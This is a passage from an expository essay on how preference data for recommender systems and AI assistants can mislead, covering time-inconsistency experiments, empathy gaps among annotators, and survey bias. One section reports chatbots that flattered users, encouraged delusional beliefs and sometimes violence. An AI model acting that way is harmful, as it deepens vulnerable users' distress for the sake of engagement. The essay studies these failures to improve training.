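A deeper problem is that the proof separates a fast effect from a slow one but only assumes that the slow effect is a benefit. If a product created a lasting habit that the user regretted, the learner would count the habit as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, though they cite evidence that benefit and long-term retention are positively correlated. A simple count of return visits, which OpenAI has said it pays attention to, is harder to interpret than their estimate because it adds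 the two effects together. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily users by serving content so moreish that people keep coming back.

### Anchoring value to one signal

Designers can also start from a single signal whose meaning they think they know. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat whether a user values an item as a hidden fact and tie it to one such signal, which they call an anchor. They applied the method to recommended notifications on Twitter, using three days of data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

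They then drew a diagram of which actions affect which others, and used it with the anchor to infer how strongly each action indicated value. The probability that the user valued the notification started at 50 percent and rose to 65 percent if the user clicked on it, 84 percent if they followed a link, and 93 percent if they replied.

These figures depend heavily on the diagram. People often open a notification before they decide to dismiss it, and an earlier version of the model left this connection out. In that version, a click lowered the probability of value to 32 percent. The correction is sensible, but Milli and colleagues made it after seeing implausible results, and they judged the final model mainly by whether it ranked actions as they expected. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone. They propose a more independent test, comparing the inferred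 values with users' survey answers, but they don't report the results of one.

The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. People press "See less often" in the moment, so the button can register annoyance but may miss temptation. The woman wouldn't press it at midnight on an episode she was eager to watch. In principle, the platform could instead use her answer to a survey the next morning as the anchor, and it would then learn which of her midnight actions predict that she is glad she watched.

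### Whose benefit the model counts

Using the morning answer as the anchor gives her later judgment priority over what she wanted at midnight. Kleinberg and colleagues do something similar when they measure benefit only by the reflective self. The impulsive self's pleasure helps determine how long she stays, but it adds nothing to $S$. Suppose instead that we count this pleasure, and that each unwanted item gives her 0.5 of it. At $p = 5/6$ her benefit would then be 2.5 instead of 0. If each unwanted item gave her 1, her benefit would be 5 however long she stayed. She would still quit above 5/6, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Counting the impulsive self's pleasure therefore doesn't change the model's prediction about quitting, but it may undermine the claim that the longest sessions do her no good.

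Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. The distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't establish that such an agent exists. Reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support automatic thinking, so nobody should assume that it has consistent preferences of its own.

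Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a person with Joe's feelings but with perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning when he takes whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, and there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover. Similarly, if the woman has no settled view of what an evening of clips is worth compared with an evening of reading, $v$ and $W$ have no true values for the platform to find.

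Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy. They also accept that models that treat a person as two selves may fit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail.

One reply is that reconstructing preferences doesn't require an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases the practice on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. For example, the woman may intend to sleep at eleven, know that another clip will prevent it, and watch anyway. An observer can see that her attitudes conflict without imagining a second person inside her. This answers the complaint about psychology well, but it doesn't by itself favor the reflective self, since she could also resolve the conflict by giving up her plan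 to sleep.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of reconstructed preferences was one of their targets, holds that satisfying someone's preferences is not the same as making her life go well, although her preferences are usually good evidence of what would. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. If preferences are only evidence, the platform has to ask which self is better informed about the matter at hand, but it doesn't have to decide which self is the real one. The reflective self probably knows more about how tired she will be tomorrow, but the impulsive self may know more about how much she is enjoying the clips.

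The case for favoring a user's reflective self is strongest when she has already acted on her reflective preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people add break reminders to their feeds as the platform raises engagement. Someone who adds a reminder has shown that she wants help stopping, and the platform can give it without a theory of her real self. The platform lacks this evidence for a user who never asks for help. She may be content with her long evenings on the feed, or she may not have noticed how long they are.

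## Experiments on choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

The viewers in the last two sections were invented, so their behavior cannot show how often real people change their minds as a choice gets closer. Experimenters can measure this by offering people the same options twice, once well in advance and once on the spot. The clearest such experiment used snacks.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

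For *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen visited workplaces in Amsterdam and offered employees free snacks. Each person chose one snack for delivery a week later, from apples, bananas, two kinds of chocolate bar, crisps and nuts. The researchers returned as promised with plenty of every kind and asked what each person wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. When some people asked whether the researchers knew what they had picked before, the researchers said no and showed them a list containing only names.

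The 200 participants formed four groups of 50, which differed in whether people were likely to be hungry (late afternoon) or full (just after lunch) on each occasion.

| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Chose fruit a week ahead | Fruit choosers who switched | Others who switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 of 50 | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 23 of 50 | 82% | 7% |
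| Hungry | Full | 28 of 50 | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 37 of 50 | 62% | 8% |

In total, 99 people chose fruit a week ahead, and about 70 of them switched to a less healthy snack at delivery. Of the 101 who had chosen a less healthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. The share choosing a less healthy snack therefore rose from about half to 83 percent.

Each person chose from the same free options both times. In the first and last rows of the table, hunger was about the same too. People who were full on both occasions could predict their later appetite from their current one, yet 62 percent of the fruit choosers among them still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the desire is, but they demand more restraint of their future selves than of themselves now.

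The procedure had some weaknesses. The advance choice always came first, and when people felt bound by it, the researchers reminded them that they could have anything. The reminder may have encouraged switching, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the switches went in one direction.

Men and women made similar choices a week ahead, but women chose significantly more unhealthy snacks than men on the spot. A researcher who collected only the advance choices would have concluded that the two groups wanted the same things.

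### Should and want

Psychologists call the choice between the apple and the chocolate bar a should-want conflict, in which the option a person thinks they ought to take differs from the one they feel drawn to. In 1998, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni attributed such conflicts to a want self and a should self, which resemble the impulsive and reflective selves in the model of the video feed. The should self has more influence over decisions about the distant future.

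Pure discounting requires only one self, and a person's choice shouldn't change unless the timing does. In the should-want account, other features of the situation can strengthen the should self or the want self, so her choice could change even when the delay stays the same.

In their review *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) bring the two accounts closer together by defining a want option as one that gives more benefit than the should option when consumed, but less in total afterward. Under this definition, present bias alone is enough to produce the conflict, so an experiment that varies only delay, as Read and van Leeuwen's did, can't show which account is right.

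Someone also has to decide which options are the shoulds, which is easy for apples and chocolate but harder for an assistant's replies. If the woman with the assistant asked her friends, they might well say that she should want candor, but their answer would show only that candor sounds virtuous, not that it would do her more good.

### Films and lottery tickets

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, applied the same idea to highbrow and lowbrow films. People chose a series of films either all at once, so that many were for later, or one at a time. As predicted, people who chose all at once picked more highbrow films. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with lottery tickets, where the virtuous option was a ticket for a later prize draw and the tempting one was an instant-win ticket. Both experiments used real choices.

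Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*. They studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail service, who rented 101,545 films over four months in 2006. Customers decided what to rent days before they decided what to watch. They could keep three DVDs at a time for as long as they liked, and the company sent films in the order of each customer's list when they were in stock.

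To place films on a scale from want to should, the researchers had 145 American volunteers rate a sample of them. They then used features such as genre and age to predict scores for the company's whole library. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, scored as the strongest should, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the other end. The same customer would be expected to keep the documentary about a day and a half longer.

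The researchers also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. They counted a pair as reversed if the customer returned the second film first. Customers reversed 13.3 percent of pairs when the first film was more of a should than the second, and 11.3 percent when it was more of a want. The gap was 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for the customer and the length of the films.

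This gap is small but probably understates the effect. In some pairs, the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so no reversal was possible. On the other hand, the company recorded returns, not viewing, so a customer who kept a documentary for a week may have watched it on the first night.

### Groceries ordered one to five days ahead

The delay between choosing groceries online and receiving them varies from order to order. *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) analyzed over a million orders that customers of a North American grocer placed in 2005, one to five days before delivery, and compared each customer's orders with one another.

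Among orders placed two to five days in advance, baskets were slightly more virtuous with each extra day. The share of spending on fresh food rose by 0.24 percentage points per day, or 37 cents in an average order of about $155. The share spent on treats fell by 0.04 points per day, or 7 cents. Total spending fell by about 2 percent per day, perhaps because people who order further ahead know less about what they will need.

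Orders for the next day did not fit the pattern, as they had about the same mix as orders placed two days ahead. In a follow-up survey of 230 people, those who imagined ordering for the next day listed more food for specific meals, and respondents said such food was more often a "should" food. This may explain the exception, though the orders in the survey were imaginary.

These results don't fit the quasi-hyperbolic model well, because it predicts the same mix of groceries at two days ahead as at five. A true hyperbola allows a gradual change, and so does a "should" self whose influence grows the further ahead people choose. But a hyperbola predicts the largest change between one day and two, and the data show no change there.

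The bigger problem is that customers chose their own delivery dates. A person who orders five days ahead may be having an organized week, and she may eat more vegetables in organized weeks regardless of when she orders. Milkman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this explanation from a conflict between selves. Their study also doesn't record reversals, because nobody chose the same basket twice.

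### Other reasons to change one's mind

People may change their minds because they have learned something. A renter might read a bad review of the documentary while it is in the mail. If different people learn different things, they should switch in both directions, and with the films they largely did. The percentages above amount to about 800 reversals when the should film came first and about 670 when the want film did. Most reversals at Quickflix therefore had causes other than a should-want conflict, and only the difference between the two numbers is evidence of such a conflict. With the snacks, about 70 switches went one way and five the other. The snacks were also familiar, so people had little to learn about them in a week.

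A wish for variety is a more serious problem for the experiment in which people chose films all at once. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, found that people who choose several items together for later pick more variety than people who choose each item just before consuming it. They attribute this mainly to people imagining the occasions as closer together than they will be, and so expecting to tire of repetition, and to people treating choices made together as a single collection. A viewer who would pick a comedy every night might therefore include one documentary when she picks three films at once, which makes her list look more virtuous even though she only wanted a change. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman predicted and found that choosing all at once increased both variety and virtuous choices, so their design doesn't cleanly separate the two effects. Read and van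 Leeuwen's participants chose a single snack each time, so a wish for variety could hardly have affected their choices.

People may also be unsure what they will be in the mood for. A renter could sensibly keep a documentary at home for the rare evening when she wants to watch it, so leaving it unwatched for weeks need not be a failure of self-control. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers who had rented more films showed less of a delay for should films. If the delay were sensible, they reason, experience wouldn't reduce it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since experienced customers may have become better at predicting their moods.

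The researchers also asked 121 people who had returned films in the wrong order why. About 65 percent said the want film was more appealing when the time came, and 31 percent said they were saving the should film for the right mood. Only 4 percent said they had kept the should film because they liked it so much. Those who were waiting for the right mood may have been planning sensibly, or they may have kept expecting a mood that never came.

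Uncertainty about taste explains the snack results less well. Someone who is unsure what she will want should pick whatever she is most likely to want, and should then be happy with her choice more often than not. But about 70 percent of the fruit choosers switched. Uncertainty could explain this only if they thought being stuck with chocolate when they wanted fruit was much worse than being stuck with fruit when they wanted chocolate.

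### Money and effort

Experiments with money give weaker evidence of present bias than experiments with snacks do. A person who receives a payment today doesn't have to spend it today, so her choice between payment dates may reveal little about when she wants to enjoy something. Several experiments with money failed to find the expected bias. In 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger reported very little of it in choices about payments, but considerably more in choices about when to do tedious work. A later meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of studies using one common method found present bias on average. It also found large differences between studies and signs that researchers had selectively reported results in favor of the bias.

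The comfort of a flattering reply is more like a snack than a payment, because the user enjoys it as soon as she reads the reply. This is a reason to expect some present bias in ratings of assistants. But the effects described above range from about 70 percent of fruit choosers to a gap of one or two percentage points among film renters, so a developer can't use them to predict how large the bias will be.

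### Collecting labels before and during use

A developer could adapt the snack experiment to an assistant. A user would read a candid reply and a comforting one to a problem like hers, and choose which kind she wants the next time she has such a problem. When one came up a week later, the assistant would offer her both kinds again. She would have to believe that the assistant would follow her advance choice, just as people in the Amsterdam experiment believed they would get the snack they had picked. If she knew her choice would have no effect, she may be more likely to choose the kind of reply she would like to be seen as wanting.

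The developer should count switches in both directions. If about as many users switched from comfort to candor as from candor to comfort, the switches would probably reflect chance or the details of each case. If nearly all the switches were toward comfort, there would be a systematic cause, but after a quarrel that could be anger or new facts as easily as delay. Comments on a job application would be a better test of delay alone, especially if users saw the same draft and the same two replies both times.

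Asking people in advance may affect what they do later. Among people who were full when their snack arrived, about 15 of the 50 who had also been full when choosing ahead ended up taking fruit, compared with about nine of the 50 who had been hungry when choosing ahead. The first group had planned to eat more fruit, and Read and van Leeuwen suggest that a plan still has some influence on people even though most break it. They made this comparison after seeing the data, and the numbers are small. A developer could test for this effect by asking some users only on the spot.

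The right lead time is also unclear. In the grocery data, a few extra days seem to make little difference once a choice is a day or two away, but those customers picked their own dates. A developer could assign lead times at random, from a few minutes to a week, and see at what lead time the answers begin to change.

Even after a well-run experiment of this kind, the developer would have two sets of labels and would still have to decide which to train on. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman end their study by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. We can't answer that by counting how often people reverse their choices, but it would help to ask them the next day whether they were glad they ate that snack or read that reply.

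## Experiments on judging calmly and acting under emotion

The woman who asked for candor on Monday was calm, and by Friday night she was angry. The snack experiment suggests that delay can reverse a choice without any change of mood. A change of mood may also be enough on its own, and psychologists have tested this by asking people the same questions in calm and emotional states.

### The gap in both directions

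In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, craving, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". He argues that strong ones crowd out almost every other goal while they last, and that people give them too little weight when thinking about their own past or future, or about somebody else. The second claim is the basis of the hot-cold empathy gap, which affects angry people as well as calm ones. An angry person underestimates how much her anger has changed what she wants, so she expects to keep wanting the same thing.

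The gap differs from present bias because the person's state causes it, not the delay. Suppose the woman, while still angry, chooses a reply for a quarrel she may have next month. Present bias alone would lead her to choose candor, since the comfort is a month away, but if she is projecting her anger onto next month, she will choose comfort.

A study of heroin users came close to this test. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports that people who had just received a maintenance dose of an opioid valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as people who were asked shortly before their maintenance dose. The extra dose was a week away for both groups, so present bias can't explain the difference. Hunger had a similar effect on the snacks people chose for the following week.

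Unlike those two results, a 2008 experiment by Sayette and colleagues shows which group predicted better. According to the reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap*, smokers predicted how much they would value smoking in a second session. Those who predicted in a calm state guessed too low, while those who predicted in a hot state did not.

Emotion can also produce choices that look like present bias. Loewenstein argues that hunger makes a person impatient for food but not for money, and only when one option is to eat immediately. Kim and Zauberman (2013) link sexual cues to broader impatience, including in financial decisions, and suggest that arousal changes how long a delay seems. Either way, a service that estimated the woman's β from her angry evenings might find strong present bias and wrongly predict it for her calm ones.

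### Answers given calm and aroused

Ariely and Loewenstein recruited 35 male students at Berkeley to answer questions about sex on a laptop at home. The men answered on a scale from 0 ("no") through 50 ("possibly") to 100 ("yes"). In the aroused sessions, they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 percent or higher. Eleven answered only when calm, so the main comparison uses the 24 who answered in both states, at least a day apart.

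| Statement, shortened | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history | 88 | 69 |
| Would use a condom even if she might change her mind while he fetched it | 86 | 60 |
| Would say "I love you" to improve his chances of sex | 30 | 51 |
| Would keep trying to have sex after his date said no | 20 | 45 |
| A woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws | 92 | 92 |

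The men knew as much about pregnancy when aroused as when calm, but they were less willing to take precautions. Arousal therefore seems to have changed how they weighed the risks rather than what they believed about them.

Twelve of the men answered the questions while calm, then while aroused, then while calm again. Their second set of calm answers didn't differ significantly from the first, so recent arousal apparently didn't lead them to revise their predictions. With only 12 men, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

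The experiment is stronger evidence that arousal changes people's answers than that calm people mispredict their behavior. Ariely and Loewenstein reason that a calm man who understood the effect of arousal would have allowed for it in his answers. That reasoning holds only if he expected to be aroused in the situations described. They also didn't observe any behavior, so they couldn't check which answers were more accurate, though they suspect the aroused ones were.

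Arousal might instead have made the men more willing to admit what they already felt. Ariely and Loewenstein doubt this, because the effect was about as large for questions that were unlikely to embarrass anyone. In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt suggest that the aroused men may have answered some questions almost at random, because they had the harder task of managing the photographs, the arousal rating and the questions together. Their answers averaged about 53, close to the middle of the scale, on the questions where arousal should have raised the score.

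But random answers can't explain all the results. They would have pulled the average answer about pregnancy down from 92 toward 50, and that average didn't change. They also couldn't have raised an average that was already above 50, yet the average for being able to imagine sex with a 40-year-old woman rose from 58 to 77.

### The replication record

Imhoff and Schmidt repeated the test in two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 participants, including women. Participants listened to either an erotic or a neutral story and then estimated how likely they were to do various things. Both men and women gave higher estimates for sexual behavior after the erotic story.

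Their estimates for non-sexual behavior that people usually hold back didn't change. This is evidence against the idea that arousal simply makes people care less about how they look to others. In a pilot study, Imhoff and Schmidt had told people to answer as if they hardly cared what others thought, and this raised the sexual and non-sexual scores by similar amounts. If arousal worked the same way, it should also have raised both.

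For their replication, Imhoff and Schmidt chose eight questions that had shown especially large differences in the original study. They left out the explicit questions about date rape, so their results don't confirm the most disturbing answers in the table. They also mention earlier experiments that found no clear overall effect of arousal.

Other studies have also found that arousal affects sexual decisions, though the size of the effect varies. Crosby (2021) cites later studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis, found a smaller effect than Ariely and Loewenstein's 2006 study. Its physical measures of arousal also didn't match what participants reported, which is a concern because the 2006 study relied entirely on self-reports.

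Researchers also disagree about whether the effect extends to unrelated choices. Crosby describes an experiment in which aroused men and women both took more risks at blackjack, and Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused participants were more short-sighted and risk-seeking about money. Imhoff and Schmidt's null result suggests a narrower effect. The answer would matter to a developer because, if anger affects only related choices, the woman's Friday ratings of replies about her sister may be unusual while her ratings of replies about her taxes remain normal.

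Most of this evidence concerns sexual arousal and what people say they would do. Loewenstein's theory covers anger and grief too, but the size of the effect in one state is a poor basis for predicting its size in another.

### Judging somebody else's emotions

An annotator, a person who labels training data, has to judge how a reply would affect somebody else. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) propose that people make such judgments in two steps. They first imagine how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. If they underestimate their own reaction, they will usually underestimate the other person's too, even if they know exactly how similar they are.

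In one of their studies, participants read about three hikers who had gone without food for days, and 79 percent described imagining themselves in the hikers' place. In another, 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth, then rated how much they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women averaged 1.27 for the man with cancer, and men averaged 0.98 for the mother, so people used themselves as a guide even to experiences they could never have.

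About half of the students listed an experience of their own that they considered similar, such as a bad case of flu or anger at a professor over a grade. An annotator who reads a conversation with a grieving user may likewise draw on a much milder experience. These two studies measured how people believed they had made their judgments, not how accurate the judgments were, but Van Boven and colleagues' broader review concludes that errors in predicting one's own reactions partly explain errors in predicting other people's.

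### Two errors a calm annotator could make

A calm annotator may undervalue comfort that the user needed. Loewenstein says it makes good sense to eat when hungry and take painkillers when in pain, and that visceral factors lead people astray mainly when they are intense. By the same reasoning, someone who has just been hurt may be right to want comfort. An annotator who isn't hurt may see a warm reply as padding.

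The same annotator may overestimate how well the user would resist flattery. A calm reader who sees that a reply is one-sided may assume that the user will see it too. This error makes the annotator too lenient on flattery, even though the first makes them too harsh on comfort, so the gap doesn't simply push labels toward candor.

Suppose a candid reply is worth 4 to an angry user, and the annotator values it correctly. A comforting reply that takes no side is worth 6. A flattering reply gives the user 9 in comfort, but there is a 75 percent chance that she will act on it and lose 12, so its expected value is zero. The annotator imagines only a third of the comfort in each reply and puts the chance that the user acts on the flattery at 10 percent.

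| Reply | Value to the user | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 6 | 2 |
| Candid | 4 | 4 |
| Flattering | 0 | 1.8 |

Under the logistic rule, the annotator picks the candid reply over the comforting one 88 percent of the time, though the comforting one is better for her. She picks the comforting reply over the flattering one only 55 percent of the time, though the true difference between them is six points. An assistant trained on these labels would be too cold, and its reward model would barely distinguish comfort from flattery.

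Developers could ask annotators to rate comfort and endorsement separately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on single-session preferences teaches models to confuse the two. They point to press reports about people whose chatbots encouraged beliefs increasingly detached from reality. Relatives who later read the conversations said the users had come to take ordinary supportive phrases as confirmation of those beliefs. An annotator who saw one such phrase on its own might well have rated it as harmless kindness.

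### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied conversations of this kind. They collected logs totaling 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as the chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a language model apply them to every message. They then labeled a sample of 560 messages themselves, reading each one with the three before it.

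The users often wrote warmly to the chatbot. One thanked it for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for". After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Measured by engagement, these longer conversations would have counted as successes, but the users or their relatives later reported harm.

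Users never rated or coded the messages, so the study doesn't measure disagreement between users and outside coders. It supports only a contrast between what users wrote at the time and the harm that they or others reported later. The researchers also selected people because of that harm, so the logs can't show how often similar conversations leave people content. The logs also can't show that emotion caused the contrast, because a user who believes that a chatbot is conscious differs from a coder in beliefs as well as feelings.

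The coding scheme shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate comfort from flattery. Moore and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding. More than a third of the chatbots' messages contained such a summary, and some of these may have been what a distressed user needed. The paper reports sycophancy in over 70 percent of chatbot messages in one passage and over 80 percent in another. Both totals therefore include behavior that isn't necessarily harmful.

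Even calm coders who knew the scheme well often disagreed. Their agreement on the sample was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two of the researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots then encouraged violence, with 33 percent of cases in one passage and 17 percent in another.

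### An experiment on annotators' emotions

None of these experiments changed annotators' emotions and then measured which replies they preferred. A developer could do so by randomly assigning annotators to recall a recent quarrel, something funny or an ordinary errand. They would all then compare candid, comforting and flattering replies to the same conversations, some with angry users and some about neutral matters such as taxes. The funny memory would help separate the effect of anger from that of emotional arousal in general.

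If an empathy gap affects the labels, angry annotators should choose comfort or flattery more often than calm ones, mainly in the conversations with angry users. A similar shift in the conversations about taxes would suggest that mood affects the labels more broadly. All annotators should have equally demanding tasks, including some factual questions with clear answers to detect random clicking.

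The developer should also ask annotators to predict which reply the user would choose and whether she would act on it. With users' consent, it could compare these predictions with what users chose at the time and did afterward. This would test the two errors separately, because an annotator might correctly predict that the user wants comfort and still underestimate how much she trusts flattery.

Angry annotators might match the users' choices more closely without producing better labels, since they might share the users' weakness for flattery. The users could therefore rate the same replies again a week later. If calm annotators agreed more with those later ratings, the developer would have some reason to keep annotators calm, and could ask the users how much comfort they had needed.

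## Survey-method studies of answers given to look good

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, as in a survey. It can differ from what they do even when they aren't acting out of temptation or anger. The woman with the assistant might like flattery as much on Monday as on Friday, and ask for candor anyway because the request makes her look mature. If so, her will doesn't fail on Friday, because she never wanted candor.

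### Wishes and poses

A man who tells his doctor that he wants to smoke less may mean it and still light a cigarette on the way home. Or he may only want the doctor to think he is trying. He says and does the same things in both cases, but he would welcome help only if he meant what he said.

Psychologists distinguish impression management, which is aimed at others, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. A woman who says she wants criticism may sincerely believe it because she has always seen herself that way, and she would then give the same answer even if no one else would see it.

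A small extension of the choice rule shows what a pose does to a reward model. Let $s$ be the credit she gets, from others or from herself, for saying she prefers candor, and let $k$ be how much her answer affects the replies she will receive:

$$P(\text{says candor}) = \sigma\big(k\,[r(\text{candor}) - r(\text{flattery})] + s\big)$$

Suppose that she prefers flattery by one point and that $k$ is 1. If she gets no credit for asking for candor, so that $s$ is 0, she asks for it 27 percent of the time. If $s$ is 2, she asks for it 73 percent of the time, and a learner that ignores $s$ would infer that she prefers candor by one point. With $s$ still at 2, she asks for candor 88 percent of the time if her answer affects nothing and $k$ is 0, and 12 percent of the time if much depends on her answer and $k$ is 4. Researchers can therefore try to measure the distortion by removing the credit or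 raising the stakes.

### Removing the audience

The simplest method is to assign people at random to answer with or without their names. A difference between the groups is evidence that being identifiable affects how people answer. The comparison misses self-deception, as well as people who don't trust the promise of anonymity. Anonymous respondents may also take less care, and random answers can be mistaken for honesty if they make a virtuous option less popular.

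A list experiment gives people a stronger reason to feel safe, because nobody has to admit to the sensitive statement individually. Half of them see four harmless statements, such as "I use the assistant for work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "After an argument, I want the assistant to take my side." If the groups average 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15 percent agree with it when asked directly, with their names attached, the 25-point difference estimates the bias.

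That protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people and a typical spread of counts (a standard deviation of 1), the list estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 2 for the direct question. A developer also can't train on the result as it would on ordinary labels, because the method never reveals what any one person wants. The developer could use the result only to judge how far to distrust the labels it already has.

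The economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood proposed another approach in 2009, called inferred valuation. They asked people what somebody else would pay for a product rather than what they themselves would pay. Exaggerating a stranger's virtue does little to make people look good, and they probably draw on their own preferences when they guess. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to ask people which reply most users would choose after a quarrel.

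But the guess can be wrong for other reasons. Someone who thinks she is unusually mature will expect too much weakness in others. If she is calm and the strangers are angry, the hot-cold empathy gap may distort her guess even though she isn't trying to look good.

### Real and hypothetical payment

Economists have the largest body of evidence, because they can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. They call the difference hypothetical bias. A 2001 meta-analysis by List and Gallet found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. The exaggeration was smaller for private goods than for public ones.

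An average ratio of three can misrepresent the typical study. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) is limited to 28 studies that used the same procedure for real and hypothetical values. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was only 1.35, and a few very large ratios pulled the average well above it. The later *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2020) covers 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that hypothetical values overstate real ones by a factor of two.

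For ordinary consumer goods the bias seems smaller still. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put it at about 21 percent on average, based on 77 studies. They also found that indirect methods, which infer a value from people's choices among products instead of asking them to name a price, are less accurate than direct ones, contrary to a common belief among marketing researchers. Asking less directly therefore doesn't necessarily produce more honest answers.

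The smaller bias for consumer goods is consistent with people exaggerating to look good, since offering to overpay for a toaster earns little admiration. But people also know more about toasters than about wetlands, so they may guess more accurately what they would pay. They also have another reason to exaggerate for public goods, because a high answer may help get the wetland protected at someone else's expense. The meta-analyses measure only the total gap, not how much of it comes from social desirability.

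Researchers have tried several remedies, and Penn and Hu (2018) report in *Understanding hypothetical bias* that three of them help. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay (a method called "cheap talk"), convince them that their answers will have consequences, or ask how certain they are and discount the doubtful answers.

Developers can't use any of these ratios to correct preference labels. An economist can halve a stated price, but halving the score difference between candor and flattery still leaves candor ahead, even if people actually prefer flattery. The studies do suggest a reason for concern about paid raters, whose $k$ in the formula above is close to zero because the reply they choose has no later effect on them.

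### The self-driving car surveys

Surveys about self-driving cars provide a well-known example of people endorsing one product and wanting another. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans, paying each respondent 25 cents. They asked respondents about cars that would have to kill either their own passengers or a larger number of pedestrians.

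In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people imagined riding in the car, some of them with a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths.

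In the fourth survey, which separated the questions most clearly, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying.

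A person can sincerely give both the moral answer and the buying answer. Everyone may be safer if all cars minimize deaths, while each buyer is safer still in the one car that doesn't. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. The same people also gave both answers in the same survey and didn't hide the selfish one, which suggests they weren't being hypocritical.

The surveys therefore show that people answer differently as citizens and as customers, but not that either answer is false. They also can't show a gap between words and behavior, because nobody bought a car. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the respondents may not represent Americans in general, and that opinions about such a new subject might change. In their sixth survey, the median likelihood of purchase was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimize deaths, so a rule that people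 consider moral could delay the adoption of safer cars.

Watching people drive only partly solves the problem of answers given to look good. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports on a virtual driving study, but a virtual crash hurts nobody, so a driver can still act nobly without sacrificing anything. Answers to everyday questions, such as which driving style people prefer, are easier to check against behavior.

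### Bargaining with an AI that learns

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied how people behave when they know an AI system is learning from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

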